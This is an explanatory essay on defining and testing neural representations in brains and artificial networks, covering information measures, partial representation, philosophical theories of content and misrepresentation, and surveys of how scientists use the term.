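# Defining and Testing Neural Representations: The Problem of Partial Representation

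## What it means to say that a network state represents something

A neural representation is a state inside a brain or an artificial neural network that stands for something else, usually something in the outside world. Certain cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the animal is in a particular place, and neuroscientists say that these cells represent the place. Engineers talk in the same way about networks that classify photographs. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes how early layers may pick out edges and later layers respond to parts of objects. Researchers in both fields use the word, but its meaning remains unsettled. Francis Fallon, Tomás Ryan and colleagues, in The Transmitter's *What are we talking about?* (2023), describe uses ranging from a simple correlation between a neural response and a stimulus to a full model of the world that can operate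 when the thing modelled is absent. They add that members of their group hold opposing views on the definition.

The hardest cases are states that do only part of what we expect of a representation. To describe them, we need some vocabulary for networks, a distinction between a state and what it is about, and a way to measure information.

### Units, activations and populations

An artificial neural network consists of units, simple elements that each output one number, the unit's activation. Units receive the activations of other units through connections, and each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that sets how strongly the sender affects the receiver. Munakata and McClelland (2003), in *Connectionist models of development*, a review of network models in child psychology, give the usual form. Unit i first adds up its weighted inputs:

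netᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ

Here aⱼ is the activation of sending unit j and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from j to i. The unit then passes the sum through a nonlinear function, most often the logistic function in the models they review:

aᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−netᵢ))

This squeezes any sum into a number between 0 and 1. Engineers commonly arrange the units in layers, with an input layer that takes in the data, hidden layers, and an output layer that gives the answer. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the errors in the output. Nobody assigns a job to a particular hidden unit, which raises the question of what hidden units represent.

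A neuron is the closest thing in a brain to a unit, and its firing rate, the number of electrical pulses it emits per second, is the closest thing to an activation. The comparison is loose because the timing of the pulses may matter as well as their rate. A population is a group of neurons or units, and its state at any moment is a list of numbers, one for each member. Researchers can read the whole list for a network on a computer, but for a brain they have to sample it with electrodes or estimate it from scans.

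### Vehicle and content

A state that represents something is called a vehicle, and what it represents is its content. If a unit activates when a block moves left, the vehicle is the unit's activation and the content, if it has any, is "the block is moving left". Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, describes the vehicle as a physical state or structure that has causal powers and is responsible for producing behaviour. The block may be some distance away, but the activation directly raises or lowers the activity of other units.

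Martínez (2025) points out in *Mental Representation* that the word "vehicle" also lets people discuss a state without deciding which content it has, or whether it has any. Martínez separates two questions. The status question is what makes a state a representation, and the content question is what a given representation is about. Many researchers agree that place cells represent places and not, say, days of the week, but they disagree about whether activity in the early visual areas of the brain is representational at all.

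A criterion for what counts as a representation has to exclude many candidates, because even a small network has a vast number of properties. Ten units that can each be on or off have 1,024 joint patterns, and any set of those patterns defines a property that the network has or lacks at a given moment. There are 2 to the power 1,024 such sets, a number with 309 digits. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on interpreting large language models, concludes that a property exists as soon as someone specifies a set of states, but a representation exists only where there is evidence that the distinction between those states and the rest is a stable feature of the network's own computation. That evidence can include the distinction recurring across relevant contexts and being reliably decodable, and the strongest evidence is that it causally affects what the network computes next.

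### Measuring information in bits

The least demanding condition is that the state carries information about the thing it stands for. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes this as correlation or statistical dependence, meaning that the state tends to differ when the thing differs. Information theory provides measures of this dependence, which *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) applies to neural responses.

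Entropy measures the uncertainty about a variable s that takes the values sᵢ with probabilities p(sᵢ):

H(s) = −Σᵢ p(sᵢ) log₂ p(sᵢ)

With logarithms to base 2 the result is in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options. The conditional entropy H(s|r) is the uncertainty about s that remains, on average, for someone who knows the neural response r. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

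I(s;r) = H(s) − H(s|r)

It is zero when s and r are independent, and it is symmetric, so that r carries as much information about s as s does about r. Conditional mutual information measures what r adds for someone who already knows a third variable z:

I(s;r|z) = H(s|z) − H(s|r,z)

A dot appears in one of the four quarters of a screen, each equally likely. The entropy of its position is −4 × ¼ × log₂ ¼, or 2 bits, which matches the two yes-or-no questions needed to find the dot. Unit A is on when the dot is in the left half, and unit B is on when it is in the upper half.

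| Position of the dot | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| upper left | on | on |
| lower left | on | off |
| upper right | off | on |
| lower right | off | off |

Whether A is on or off, two equally likely positions remain, so H(s|A) is 1 bit and I(s;A) is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The same holds for B alone. Once A is known, unit B determines which of the two remaining positions is the right one, so I(s;B|A) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Together the two units carry the full 2 bits.

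If a unit C copies A, C also carries 1 bit on its own, but I(s;C|A) is zero because C adds no information beyond A's. Summing the separate values for A, B and C would give 3 bits about a variable that has only 2. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, give this double counting as one reason measurements on single units cannot simply be added together.

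Conditioning can also exclude information that is already available in a network's current input. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012), a study of simulated agents that deal with moving blocks, measures the information that one node carries about a fact such as "the block is to my left or to my right", given the state of the agent's sensors.

### Four senses of "partial"

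"Partial representation" has no standard definition. Fallon and colleagues are still asking for a catalogue of what researchers mean by "representation", so the field is not close to agreeing on a taxonomy of its partial forms. The four categories below are provisional and meant for sorting the literature. The dot on the screen can illustrate all four.

A state has partial information about a variable when it removes some but not all of the uncertainty about it. Unit A, for example, indicates which side the dot is on but not its height. Pohl and colleagues measure this with a fraction they call sensitivity, I(s;r)/H(s), which runs from 0 to 1. A's sensitivity is one half. Noise also lowers sensitivity. If A responds wrongly on a random tenth of trials, its information about the dot falls from 1 bit to about 0.53 bits. Pohl and colleagues give the example of a person who is bad at telling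 trees apart and often mistakes other trees for beeches. The sensitivity of that person's "beech" state to tree species is well below 1, but species may still be the feature to which the state is most sensitive.

Partial share concerns a unit's relation to its population. Units A and B together carry all the information, but each carries only half of it. An experimenter who records only from A cannot tell whether the missing bit is in B or absent from the network. Shares do not always divide this cleanly, because some information may be available only from several units together, just as reading an encrypted message requires both the ciphertext and the key.

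In partial coverage, the state plays its supposed role for some inputs and not for others. Suppose that A follows the dot perfectly in bright light but switches on and off at random in dim light, and that half of the trials are dim. If we ignore the lighting, A is right on three quarters of the trials and carries about 0.19 bits of information about the dot. The same is true of a unit that errs at random on a quarter of all trials, whatever the light. We can tell the two units apart only by measuring bright and dim trials separately. The first then carries 1 bit in bright light and 0 in dim light, an average of 0.5, while the second carries 0.19 in both. An average over all inputs can therefore fail to distinguish partial coverage from errors spread evenly across inputs.

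This kind of coverage occurs in real networks. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with twelve layers, to add three numbers between 1 and 10. The early layers kept the three numbers separate, and the last layer held only the total. They conclude that a single layer in between represents different quantities for different inputs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, use the term "local world model" for an internal model that operates for only some states of the world. They speculate that local world models are the most one can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

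In the remaining sense, a representation is partial because it meets only some of the conditions for representing something. If A and B respond without error but every connection leading out of them is set to zero, the mutual information is still 2 bits, but none of it affects what the network does. Baker and colleagues distinguish four properties that do not always occur together: a state may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, its format may be one that later stages can readily use, and the system may in fact use it. The signals that leave the retina contain information about which object is in view, but in a format that needs much further processing. A rat's brain might hold information about the texture of a maze wall in a readable format even though texture does not help the rat find the food. Philosophers add further conditions, such as a suitable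 function or history.

### What a yes-or-no definition leaves out

A definition that sorts states into representations and everything else must classify each of these cases as one or the other. If any information above zero is enough, then a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and, as Baker and colleagues note, effects represent their causes and causes represent their effects. If the information must be complete, the novice's "beech" state doesn't count as a representation, and neither do most noisy neurons. A threshold somewhere in between seems arbitrary. Because it would consider only information, it would also count the two units with no outgoing connections as representations.

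A defender of the yes-or-no definition can reply that it was a mistake to call unit A half a representation of the dot's position, because it is a complete representation of the dot's side. This is right for the noiseless unit, and it is always worth checking whether a better description of the content would remove the partiality. The reply helps much less with the unit that is wrong on a tenth of trials, and it doesn't help at all with the unit that has no effect.

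Graded states also fit some of the psychological evidence better. Munakata and McClelland point out that the strength of an activity pattern varies with the number of units that contribute, their activation levels and the amount of noise. They connect this with the puzzle of why children often seem to know something on one test but be unaware of it on another. If a weak pattern is enough for the easier test but not the harder one, there is no single answer to whether the child has the knowledge. Baker and colleagues decline to settle on one definition of representation, and doubt that even their own group could agree on one. It seems more useful to report how much information a state carries, on which inputs, and with what effect than to rule on whether it is a representation.

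Explanations of behaviour depend on a correct account of representation. Martínez gives the example of someone who sees a cab approaching and steps out of its way, or hails it. An internal state that represents the cab would explain how the person's behaviour comes to suit the cab, but only if the state helps produce that behaviour. A state that correlates with the cab but has no effect on behaviour does not explain why the person steps aside.

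Errors are even harder to explain with mutual information, which does not change when a signal is systematically wrong. Suppose a network steers left whenever A is on. If A is reversed so that it comes on for dots on the right, it still carries 1 bit about the dot's position, but the network now steers the wrong way on every trial. Baker and colleagues give the example of prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The wearer's visual system has as much information as anyone's, but the wearer still reaches to the wrong side. The same paper also considers people who see faces in electrical outlets. If representing is only correlation, the brain state involved represents "face or outlet", and the person has made no mistake. Martínez lists room for misrepresentation among the widely agreed constraints on any theory of representation. The concept also has practical uses. When someone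 reports a 30-degree tilt as 25 degrees, Pohl and colleagues want to know whether the brain represented 25 degrees, or represented 30 and lost accuracy at a later stage.

The same uncertainty affects claims about what AI systems register internally. A researcher may train a probe, a small model that predicts some variable from recorded activations, and find that it can tell from a language model's activations whether a sentence is true. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that successful decoding does not show that a model uses the information, and that two models can have similar internal geometry without being sensitive to the same property of the input. Landau and Keren are also doubtful about inferring what large models represent from resemblances between them, partly because bigger networks offer more opportunities for chance correlations. For Li and colleagues,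 the question matters for engineering as well as science, because anyone who hopes to control a network through its internal states needs states that affect the output, and a probe can accurately decode states that do not.

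## Philosophical conditions for counting a state as a representation

Philosophers require a representation at least to carry information, and nearly all of them require more. They usually add a condition in response to a counterexample, which may be a state that meets the existing conditions but doesn't seem to represent anything, or one that seems to represent something but could never misrepresent it under those conditions. A partial case may meet one condition fully, another to some extent and a third not at all, so it matters which conditions are worth keeping.

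### Information, and why it is too common

Fred Dretske gave the information account its classic form in a 1981 book. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, starts from the same mathematics as mutual information but asks a different question. Mutual information is an average over all the signals a source might send, and Dretske wanted to know what one particular signal tells its receiver. We can average the amount of information in the news that a grandmother has had a stroke and the news that a daughter is getting married, but we can't average the news. The definition is:

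r carries the information that s is F if P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1

Here r is the signal and k is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if this is certain given the reading. The dependence must also be lawful. A thermometer carries no information about the room next door, even if both rooms happen to be equally warm, because it would show the same reading if the other room were cold.

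Dretske insisted on certainty for several reasons. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal might make it 0.91 probable that an animal is brown and 0.91 probable that it is a horse, but only 0.83 probable that it is a brown horse. The signal would then carry each piece of information but not the two together. Information would also disappear along a chain of copies. If C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, the probability of A given C can fall to about 0.83, even though each link meets the threshold. Any threshold below 1 also seemed arbitrary to Dretske.

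Dretske's definition requires certainty, so it excludes partial information about a variable. The noisy unit of the previous section, which is wrong on a tenth of trials, never carries the information that the dot is on the left, because the probability is only 0.9. Dretske replies to such worries that we always hold some background conditions fixed when we calculate the probabilities, ignoring, for instance, the possibility that a gauge's spring will break. That is reasonable for a spring in good order, but it doesn't help with noise that actually spoils one trial in ten. More recent informational theories drop the requirement of certainty, but *Informational Theories of Content and Mental* argues that they still fail to account for some kinds of error and tend to pick out the wrong link in the causal chain as the thing represented.

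Whether or not carrying information requires certainty, information is everywhere. The number of rings in a tree stump carries information about the tree's age, and a person's heart rate carries information about their excitement. Dretske accepts that voltmeters and radios carry information too, and regards it as the raw material of minds, not something only minds have. Each signal also carries many pieces of information at once. A signal that something is a square carries the information that it is a rectangle and that it is not a circle, and the sound of a doorbell carries the information that someone is pressing the button. None of this information can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrasts a child's measles spots, which can't mean measles unless the child has measles, with the sentence "Colleen currently has measles", which is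 just as meaningful when Colleen is well. Thoughts, like sentences, can be false, so a theory of thought has to explain how a physical state can be wrong.

### Horses, and cows at night

The difficulty is called the disjunction problem, and Jerry Fodor gave it its best-known form in 1984. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue about the study of networks' internal states, uses the common example of a person who looks out of the window at night and mistakes a cow for a horse. An internal state that normally becomes active for horses has become active for a cow. We want to say that the state means "horse" and misrepresents the cow.

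An example shows why this verdict can't be derived from information. A unit comes on for every horse, day or night, and for every cow seen at night, but never for a cow in daylight. Out of 100 equally likely encounters, 50 are with horses, 40 with cows by day and 10 with cows at night, so the unit comes on 60 times.

| Candidate content | Probability that it is true when the unit is on | Mutual information with the unit |
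|---|---|---|
| horse | 0.83 | 0.61 bits |
| horse, or cow at night | 1 | 0.97 bits |

On both measures, "horse, or cow at night" is the better candidate, and if that is the content, the unit is right every time. The same can be done for any reliable pattern of mistakes, because we can always add whatever caused the mistakes to the content. A researcher who looks for the variable that best matches a unit's activity will therefore tend to describe its errors as part of its meaning. The dialogue applies this point to artificial networks, where a unit that seems to stand for several unrelated things may stand for one thing and sometimes be wrong about it. The same ambiguity affects partial coverage. Before we can say that a state fails to represent horses at night, we need some reason to think it is meant to represent horses.

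One early reply was to count only what causes the state in normal conditions. Cows don't cause the state in good light, so they would not be part of its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections. Even in good light, the image of a horse on the retina causes the state as reliably as the horse does, so the content might be the image. The content might also be "horse in good light". And if the state means "horse" in good light, we still need an argument that it also means "horse" in the dark, which is the case we wanted to explain. Fodor's solution was that cows cause the state only because horses do, and not the other way round. According to the encyclopedia, no theory in this family has won general agreement.

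### Functions, and what a state is supposed to do

A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. The philosopher Ruth Millikan and others use this fact to explain how a representation can be wrong. Hearts exist today because ancestral hearts kept animals alive by pumping blood, not by making a thumping noise, so their function is to pump. Similarly, if natural selection or learning preserved an internal state because it responded to horses, its function is to indicate horses, and it malfunctions when it responds to a cow. Dretske applied the idea to learning. An internal structure acquires the function of carrying certain information while the animal learns, and that information remains its content even if the structure later fails to carry it.

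The idea also applies easily to artificial networks, since training preserves some internal states at the expense of others. But if content depends on history, no amount of recording from a finished network will reveal it, and experimenters would have to examine the training as well. Even the training may not determine the content. If no cow ever appeared at night in the training data, "horse" and "horse, or cow at night" fit the data equally well, so selection could not have favored one over the other. Egan made the general point, in a comment on the philosophy blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, that neither informational nor functional theories single out contents as precise as the ones we normally attribute to thoughts.

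The opposite objection is that defining representation by function counts too many states as representations. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, point out that evolution shaped the intestines to sense food and push it along. If having such a function were enough, the intestines would represent food and misrepresent a swallowed coin. It seems more sensible to say that they push along whatever is there. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya propose that a state represents something only if the system itself can discover that the state was wrong. Someone who mistakes a rope for a snake expects it to move and perhaps to bite, and can correct the mistake when it does neither. A network that classifies faces as old by detecting wrinkles has no such expectations, so by its own standard it makes no mistake when it labels a young face with painted wrinkles "old".

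A reader commenting on the horse-and-cow dialogue takes a similar view, that what a state means depends on what the observer goes on to predict. If the state leads them to expect a horse when they switch on a torch, and they see a cow, they were wrong. If it leads them to expect a horse or a cow with equal confidence, then "horse, or cow at night" was a fair description of what it meant. This view is attractive because it lets an experimenter investigate a state's meaning by studying its effects. But it seems too strong as a requirement on all representations. Many simple systems act on an internal state once and never check the result, and it would be odd if adding a checking mechanism elsewhere in the system turned the same state, with the same immediate effects, into a representation.

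Martínez, however, argues in *Representations are Rate-Distortion Sweet Spots* that the standard mathematical theory of information can explain without supplement what makes something a representation, at least for an important family of cases. The theory includes more than mutual information. Rate-distortion theory, for example, deals with how far a signal can be compressed for a given loss of accuracy, which requires a measure of how bad different errors are.

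### Ramsey's job description

In a 2007 book, William Ramsey argued that anyone who calls a state a representation has to show that it does a distinctive job, one that explains something because the state functions as a representation and not merely because it is a link in a causal chain. Philosophers call this the job description challenge. For example, bright light makes the pupils contract. A signal between the eye and the iris muscles carries information about the light, and evolution presumably preserved it for doing so. But we can explain the reflex by saying that light causes the signal and the signal causes the contraction, so Ramsey would ask what we gain by calling the signal a representation. He complains that people who study neural networks apply the word to almost anything between the input and the output.

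*A role for representations in inflexible behavior* calls the two sides of the resulting dispute "chauvinists" and "liberals". Chauvinists hold that representations explain behaviour only when the response doesn't depend on one specific stimulus, so they exclude the pupil reflex. Liberals allow a state to be both a causal go-between and a representation. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya side with the chauvinists on this point, using the example of a row of dominoes. The second tile's fall indicates that the first has fallen and makes the third fall, but we need only mention the second tile to explain why the third fell.

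A map is the usual example of something that clearly passes Ramsey's test. It is useful because its layout resembles that of the terrain, and someone in Buenos Aires can use a map of Tokyo to plan a trip. Facchin, in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, sets out a widely accepted analysis of such structural representations, due to Paweł Gładziejewski. The vehicle must be structurally similar to its target; the similarity must guide the system's actions towards the target; it must be able to do so while the vehicle is decoupled from the target, meaning that the target is not currently acting on it; and the system must be able to detect errors. Facchin defines structural similarity in two steps. Each relevant part of the vehicle corresponds to one part of the target, and some relation R between parts of the vehicle mirrors a relation R* between parts of the target:

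if vₐ R v_b, then tₐ R* t_b

On a street map, R might be "is to the left of" and R* "is to the west of". Without the condition about guiding action, similarity would be as easy to find as information, since with enough ingenuity we can find some correspondence between almost any two complicated things.

### Relations that help with a task

*Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018) combines many of these ideas. It starts with the system's task functions, which are outcomes that the system achieves robustly across varied circumstances and that some process, such as natural selection or learning from feedback, has stabilised. The system's internal states bear relations to the outside world that the system can exploit to achieve these outcomes. A state represents what it is related to in this way, provided that the relation helps to explain how the system achieves the outcome.

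Suppose that our horse unit controls a stable gate, and its designers trained the system to let in horses. The unit correlates with horses, and more strongly with "horse, or cow at night". The correlation with horses explains why the system succeeds at its task. Letting in cows contributes nothing to that success, so the unit represents "horse" and misrepresents the cow. In a barn for both animals, the same unit might have a different content. Heart rate doesn't count as a representation of excitement because the body does not usually rely on the correlation between them to get anything done. The account leaves some indeterminacy, since people may disagree about exactly which task the training stabilised, but that question is more definite than asking what the unit represents.

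Exploitable relations include correlation and structural similarity, which are easy to confuse. Shea (2023), in *Organized representations forming a computationally useful processing structure*, discusses the dance honeybees use to tell each other where to find nectar. More waggles mean a greater distance, so similar dances have similar meanings. But no bee compares two dances, and the relation between them carries no content of its own, so Shea considers the dances only an organised set of signals. Place cells in the rat's hippocampus may be different. When the rat is planning a route, chains of these cells become active, and choosing the shortest chain is a way of choosing the shortest path. One cell's activation of another then represents that the corresponding places are close together, which Shea considers plausibly a structural representation.

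### Harding's conditions for language models

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) adapts this tradition to networks that process text. In one example, a language model that judges whether sentences are grammatical wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, we first need to know what it would be for the model to represent a word as a verb.

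Harding divides the network at some intermediate layer. The upstream part turns each input s into a list of activations, h(s), and the downstream part turns h(s) into an output. A task D is a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is. The candidate vehicle is the pattern h(D), all the activations that the inputs of the task produce. It represents a property Z, such as part of speech, if three conditions hold:

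1. Information: the pattern h(D) carries information about Z.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform task D.
3. Misrepresentation: an individual h(s) could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z for some input s in the task.

The condition of use is meant to explain success, and the condition of misrepresentation is meant to explain failure. An activation misrepresents a word if the downstream part, processing it in the usual way, treats the word as having a label that it doesn't have. The cause may be a fault upstream or a change in the kind of input. Harding regards the conditions as building blocks that different theories can use in their own ways, not as a strict definition. Harding nevertheless turns each condition into a test, using probes and changes to the activations.

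Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, agrees with much of this but rejects the third condition. On Yetman's account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Robust behaviour need not be successful. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, but it is still a map of Toronto. A driver who keeps to the highways will navigate successfully with a map that gets everything except the highways wrong. Yetman concludes that neither accuracy nor inaccuracy explains success or failure on its own, so the possibility of misrepresentation should not be a condition.

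The maps refute the idea that accurate representations always lead to success and inaccurate ones to failure. It is less clear that they refute Harding, who requires only that error be possible and says that incorrect processing typically, though not always, makes performance worse. The highway map is itself a case of error, since it is wrong about most of the city. Dropping Harding's condition also makes it harder to settle what a state represents. The unit that responds to horses and to cows at night carries information about "horse, or cow at night", and the system can exploit that information in robust behaviour towards those animals. Nothing in Yetman's four conditions favours "horse" as the content. This may be acceptable in Yetman's argument that language models represent something, which deliberately leaves open what they represent, but it is not enough for a researcher who wants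 to say that a model has made an internal mistake.

Yetman's other objection is that Harding ties representation to a single task. Harding's conditions show only that a state represents Z for task D. But a map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre and between any other two points, and we lose some of that explanation if we explain each journey separately. The objection seems right for a state that a system uses widely. For partial coverage, however, the restriction is an advantage. If a model uses an activation pattern to judge grammar but ignores it when translating, we want to be able to say that the pattern represents part of speech for the first task and not for the second. A requirement of "robust behaviour related to part of speech" would leave us to decide how many tasks are enough. Researchers could keep Harding's conditions, apply them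 to several tasks and generalise only as far as the results support.

### Does representation come in degrees?

Several of these conditions can be met to different degrees. Structural similarity can vary in at least two ways. For example, a network's internal map of a ten-room maze might preserve the distances between all 45 pairs of rooms or only between neighbouring rooms. It might also mark each room simply as safe or dangerous, or rate the danger on an eight-step scale, which could hold up to 3 bits per room instead of 1. Both are differences in detail, which is separate from accuracy, because a coarse map can still be right about everything it shows.

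Decoupling is graded too. Suppose that an internal state r combines the current input x with a remembered or expected value m:

r = w·x + (1 − w)·m

When w is 1, the state follows the input, and when w is 0, it is decoupled from the input. W can also take any value in between, and a system might adjust it, relying more on memory in fog and more on vision in sunshine. Brain areas seem to differ similarly. Activity in the retina depends mostly on the light that reaches it. The primary visual cortex also receives signals from higher areas and can be active without visual input. The areas involved in daydreaming and planning are most active when a person pays little attention to their surroundings.

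Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in 1994 for a continuum of representation, from processes directly coupled to the environment to processes that operate independently of it. Other philosophers accept that the features come in degrees but don't conclude that representation does. That conclusion doesn't automatically follow, because an all-or-nothing outcome can depend on something that comes in degrees, as whether a lock opens depends on how well the key fits.

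For structural similarity, the more cautious view looks correct. A map that shows 500 streets represents more than one that shows 50, but it is not more of a map. The extra detail belongs to its content, not to its status as a representation. Decoupling is different because philosophers introduced it as a condition on status, to separate planning from the pupil reflex. If a state with w = 0 meets that condition and a state with w = 1 doesn't, it is hard to see what could put a state with w = 0.4 definitely on one side. Use raises the same problem, since a state may determine a system's output or influence it only slightly.

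This shows that the boundary of representation is vague, but it doesn't yet give us a scale. To say that one state is more of a representation than another, we would have to combine the features into a single measure. A detailed map that works only while the animal is looking at the maze scores well on similarity and badly on decoupling, while a rough sketch that it can use in the dark does the opposite. The arguments for graded features provide no way to weigh similarity against decoupling, and it isn't obvious what a total score would help to explain. The separate features do explain what the animal can do, since it can plan at night because the sketch works in the dark, and it can tell similar corridors apart because the map is detailed.

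### Whether we need a definition, and whether anyone has seen one

All of this assumes that we should be looking for conditions. Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, thinks this is a mistake. Philosophers notice that neuroscientists explain things by talking about representations, assume that such explanations work by attributing a special property to parts of the brain, and then try to define that property. Richmond questions the assumption and suggests that talk of representation may instead be useful because it lets scientists use the structure of one domain as a model of another.

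If you found an unfamiliar computer on a beach, you might treat its electrical pulses as 1s and 0s and its circuits as logical operations, because this gives you hypotheses about which parts affect which. Researchers have taken the same approach to the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the positions of the sun and moon. They describe a pin-and-slot part in terms of irregularities in the moon's motion, and they can argue about whether that is the right model without first settling what representation is. Richmond applies the same reasoning to place cells and to cells that respond to faces.

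Representational claims are still testable on Richmond's approach, because a model of a system's causal structure can be wrong. For example, it would be wrong to claim that a unit with no outgoing connections helps produce behaviour. But the approach doesn't supply a standard of error for the system itself. If "horse" and "horse, or cow at night" lead to equally good models of the causal structure, there may be no further basis for choosing between them. This is a problem for someone who wants to know whether the circuit has made a mistake, but not necessarily for someone who only wants to know how it works.

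Thomson and Piccinini (2018), in *Neural Representations Observed*, take almost the opposite view. They think that we have a workable definition of representation and that experimenters have already observed states that meet it. They compare this to the dispute over whether nerve fibres formed a continuous network or consisted of separate cells, which better staining and microscopes settled. They define a sensory representation as a state that a system has the function of producing, and that carries information about some fact and can guide behaviour with respect to that fact. To carry information about a fact, the state only has to make that fact more probable, whereas Dretske requires certainty.

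Thomson and Piccinini set three conditions for identifying a neural representation in the laboratory. The signal must carry information about something external, a range of similar signals must correspond systematically to a range of similar external states, and the system must use the signals to guide behaviour. A motor representation must correlate with a future state of the body or the environment, show the same kind of systematic correspondence, and cause the movement that brings that state about. Experimenters can establish the correlations with recordings, and they test the causal claims by removing tissue, stimulating it with electrodes, or switching chosen types of neuron on and off with light. Thomson and Piccinini hold that researchers have confirmed many times, in many different neural systems, that all of these criteria are met.

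Facchin's title is an obvious reply to theirs, but Facchin denies only that anyone has observed structural representations, the map-like kind. The paper examines single neurons, maps formed by many neurons, and whole spaces of possible activity. Its argument is persuasive for single neurons. A structural representation needs parts that stand for parts of its target, and nobody has found a principled way to divide one neuron's response into such parts. Few neuroscientists would say that the first pulse in a series stands for the left end of a line and the next pulse for the right end. They treat the neuron as a detector, which indicates that something is present without modelling its structure.

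Facchin also argues that no detector could become a structural representation, because a detector resembles its target by having states that follow the target's states in time, and this match ends when the system uses the detector offline. This argument is less convincing because a detector may have other relations to its target. For example, a neuron that fires faster when more objects are in view could keep that ordering when the animal only imagines them. Cases involving many neurons are harder for Facchin, and Shea directly disagrees about them, counting a chain of place cells as a structural representation.

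One can therefore consistently hold that experimenters have observed states that carry information and guide behaviour, but have not yet observed internal maps in Gładziejewski's demanding sense. But Thomson and Piccinini's case has a gap too. Their definition says that producing the state is a function of the system, and their explanation of misrepresentation relies on this, yet none of their laboratory criteria mentions function. Experimenters can record a correlation and stimulate a cell to see what the animal does, but they have to infer what the cell is for from its evolution, development or contribution to the animal's life.

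## How scientists use the word: surveys and reviews

Thomson and Piccinini think we already have a workable definition of representation. If neuroscientists share one, we should be able to find it by asking them. Researchers have tried this at least twice.

### Asking authors for a definition

For *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, Vilarroya (2017) searched for papers published from 2010 to 2015, kept those in which "represent" meant standing for something in the world, and emailed 266 of their authors. Of these, 134 were place-cell researchers, who record from single neurons in moving animals. The other 132 used multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA), in which researchers train a program to tell from a pattern of brain-scan measurements what a person is seeing or doing. Vilarroya asked how they intuitively defined representation, whether they thought it could be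 measured, what the measure would be, and what unit of analysis to use. In all, 102 answered, 14 declined and 150 did not reply.

There were about as many definitions as replies, though all but one of the authors wanted a definition to include something neural and something in the environment. Some described the relation between them with neutral verbs such as "point" or "designate", while others said that the activity carries information about a feature, encodes it, or maps and mirrors it. Vilarroya warns against reading a theory into each verb, and suggests a minimal definition that most of the authors could accept: neural activity that, in the brain's internal workings, stands for some feature of the environment. This definition excludes very little because it leaves "stands for" unexplained. Only one author restricted representation to consciousness, and the rest accepted anything from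 a single cell to a large network. They also accepted almost any statistical measure of association, though the email may have encouraged this by giving mutual information and reliable correlations as examples.

Vilarroya derives seven stricter criteria from the replies and the published research. The neural activity must have a systematic form, it must be able to stand in for the thing it represents when that thing is absent, and there must be a sound account of how the instrument's readings relate to the activity. The thing represented must be measurable, exist independently of the neural activity, and matter to the organism. The relation between the two must be reliable. The requirement that the thing matter to the organism is meant to exclude accidental discoveries. Without it, a scientist who found activity that correlated with "things that weigh less than 125 g" would have a good candidate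 for a representation of them.

Neither field meets all seven criteria. Place cells fire mainly when the animal is in the place, so it is unclear whether they can stand in for a place when the animal is elsewhere, although the same sequences of firing recur during rest and sleep. Brain scans measure blood oxygen, and each point in a scan pools many thousands of neurons. Vilarroya grades the criteria as "satisfied", "partially satisfied" or "in process", so by these grades, both textbook examples of representation only partly meet the conditions. Some of the grades are debatable. Place cells also respond to context and to what the animal expects, which Vilarroya argues don't exist independently of the animal's dealings with its surroundings, yet the summary table lists place-cell research as satisfying the independence criterion. Vilarroya also doesn't report how many respondents endorsed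 each criterion, so the list is better evidence of what a careful reader thinks these fields require than of what their members believe.

### Asking scientists to apply the word

People can often use a word competently without being able to define it. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) therefore asked researchers to apply "representation" to fictional experiments. They advertised online and sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked. Of the 736 people who completed the survey, the analysis covers 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. A large majority in each group said that cognition involves representations.

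The scenarios described activity in the fusiform face area, a brain region known for responding to faces, while someone looked at pictures. Participants rated six descriptions of the activity on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Two described a causal role, in which the activity responds to the stimulus or processes it. A third was that the activity carries information about the stimulus. The other three were that it represents the stimulus, that it is about the stimulus, and that it identifies the stimulus, all of which imply that the activity stands for something.

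| Scenario | Result for "represents" |
|---|---|
| The recording comes from one neuron, or from a whole area | No detectable difference |
| The area responds only to faces, or also to houses | Psychologists agreed more when it responded only to faces; no significant difference for neuroscientists |
| The area's activity only correlates with faces, or the area also belongs to a wider network | No detectable difference |
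| The face area responds, once, to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to deny that it misrepresented the house |

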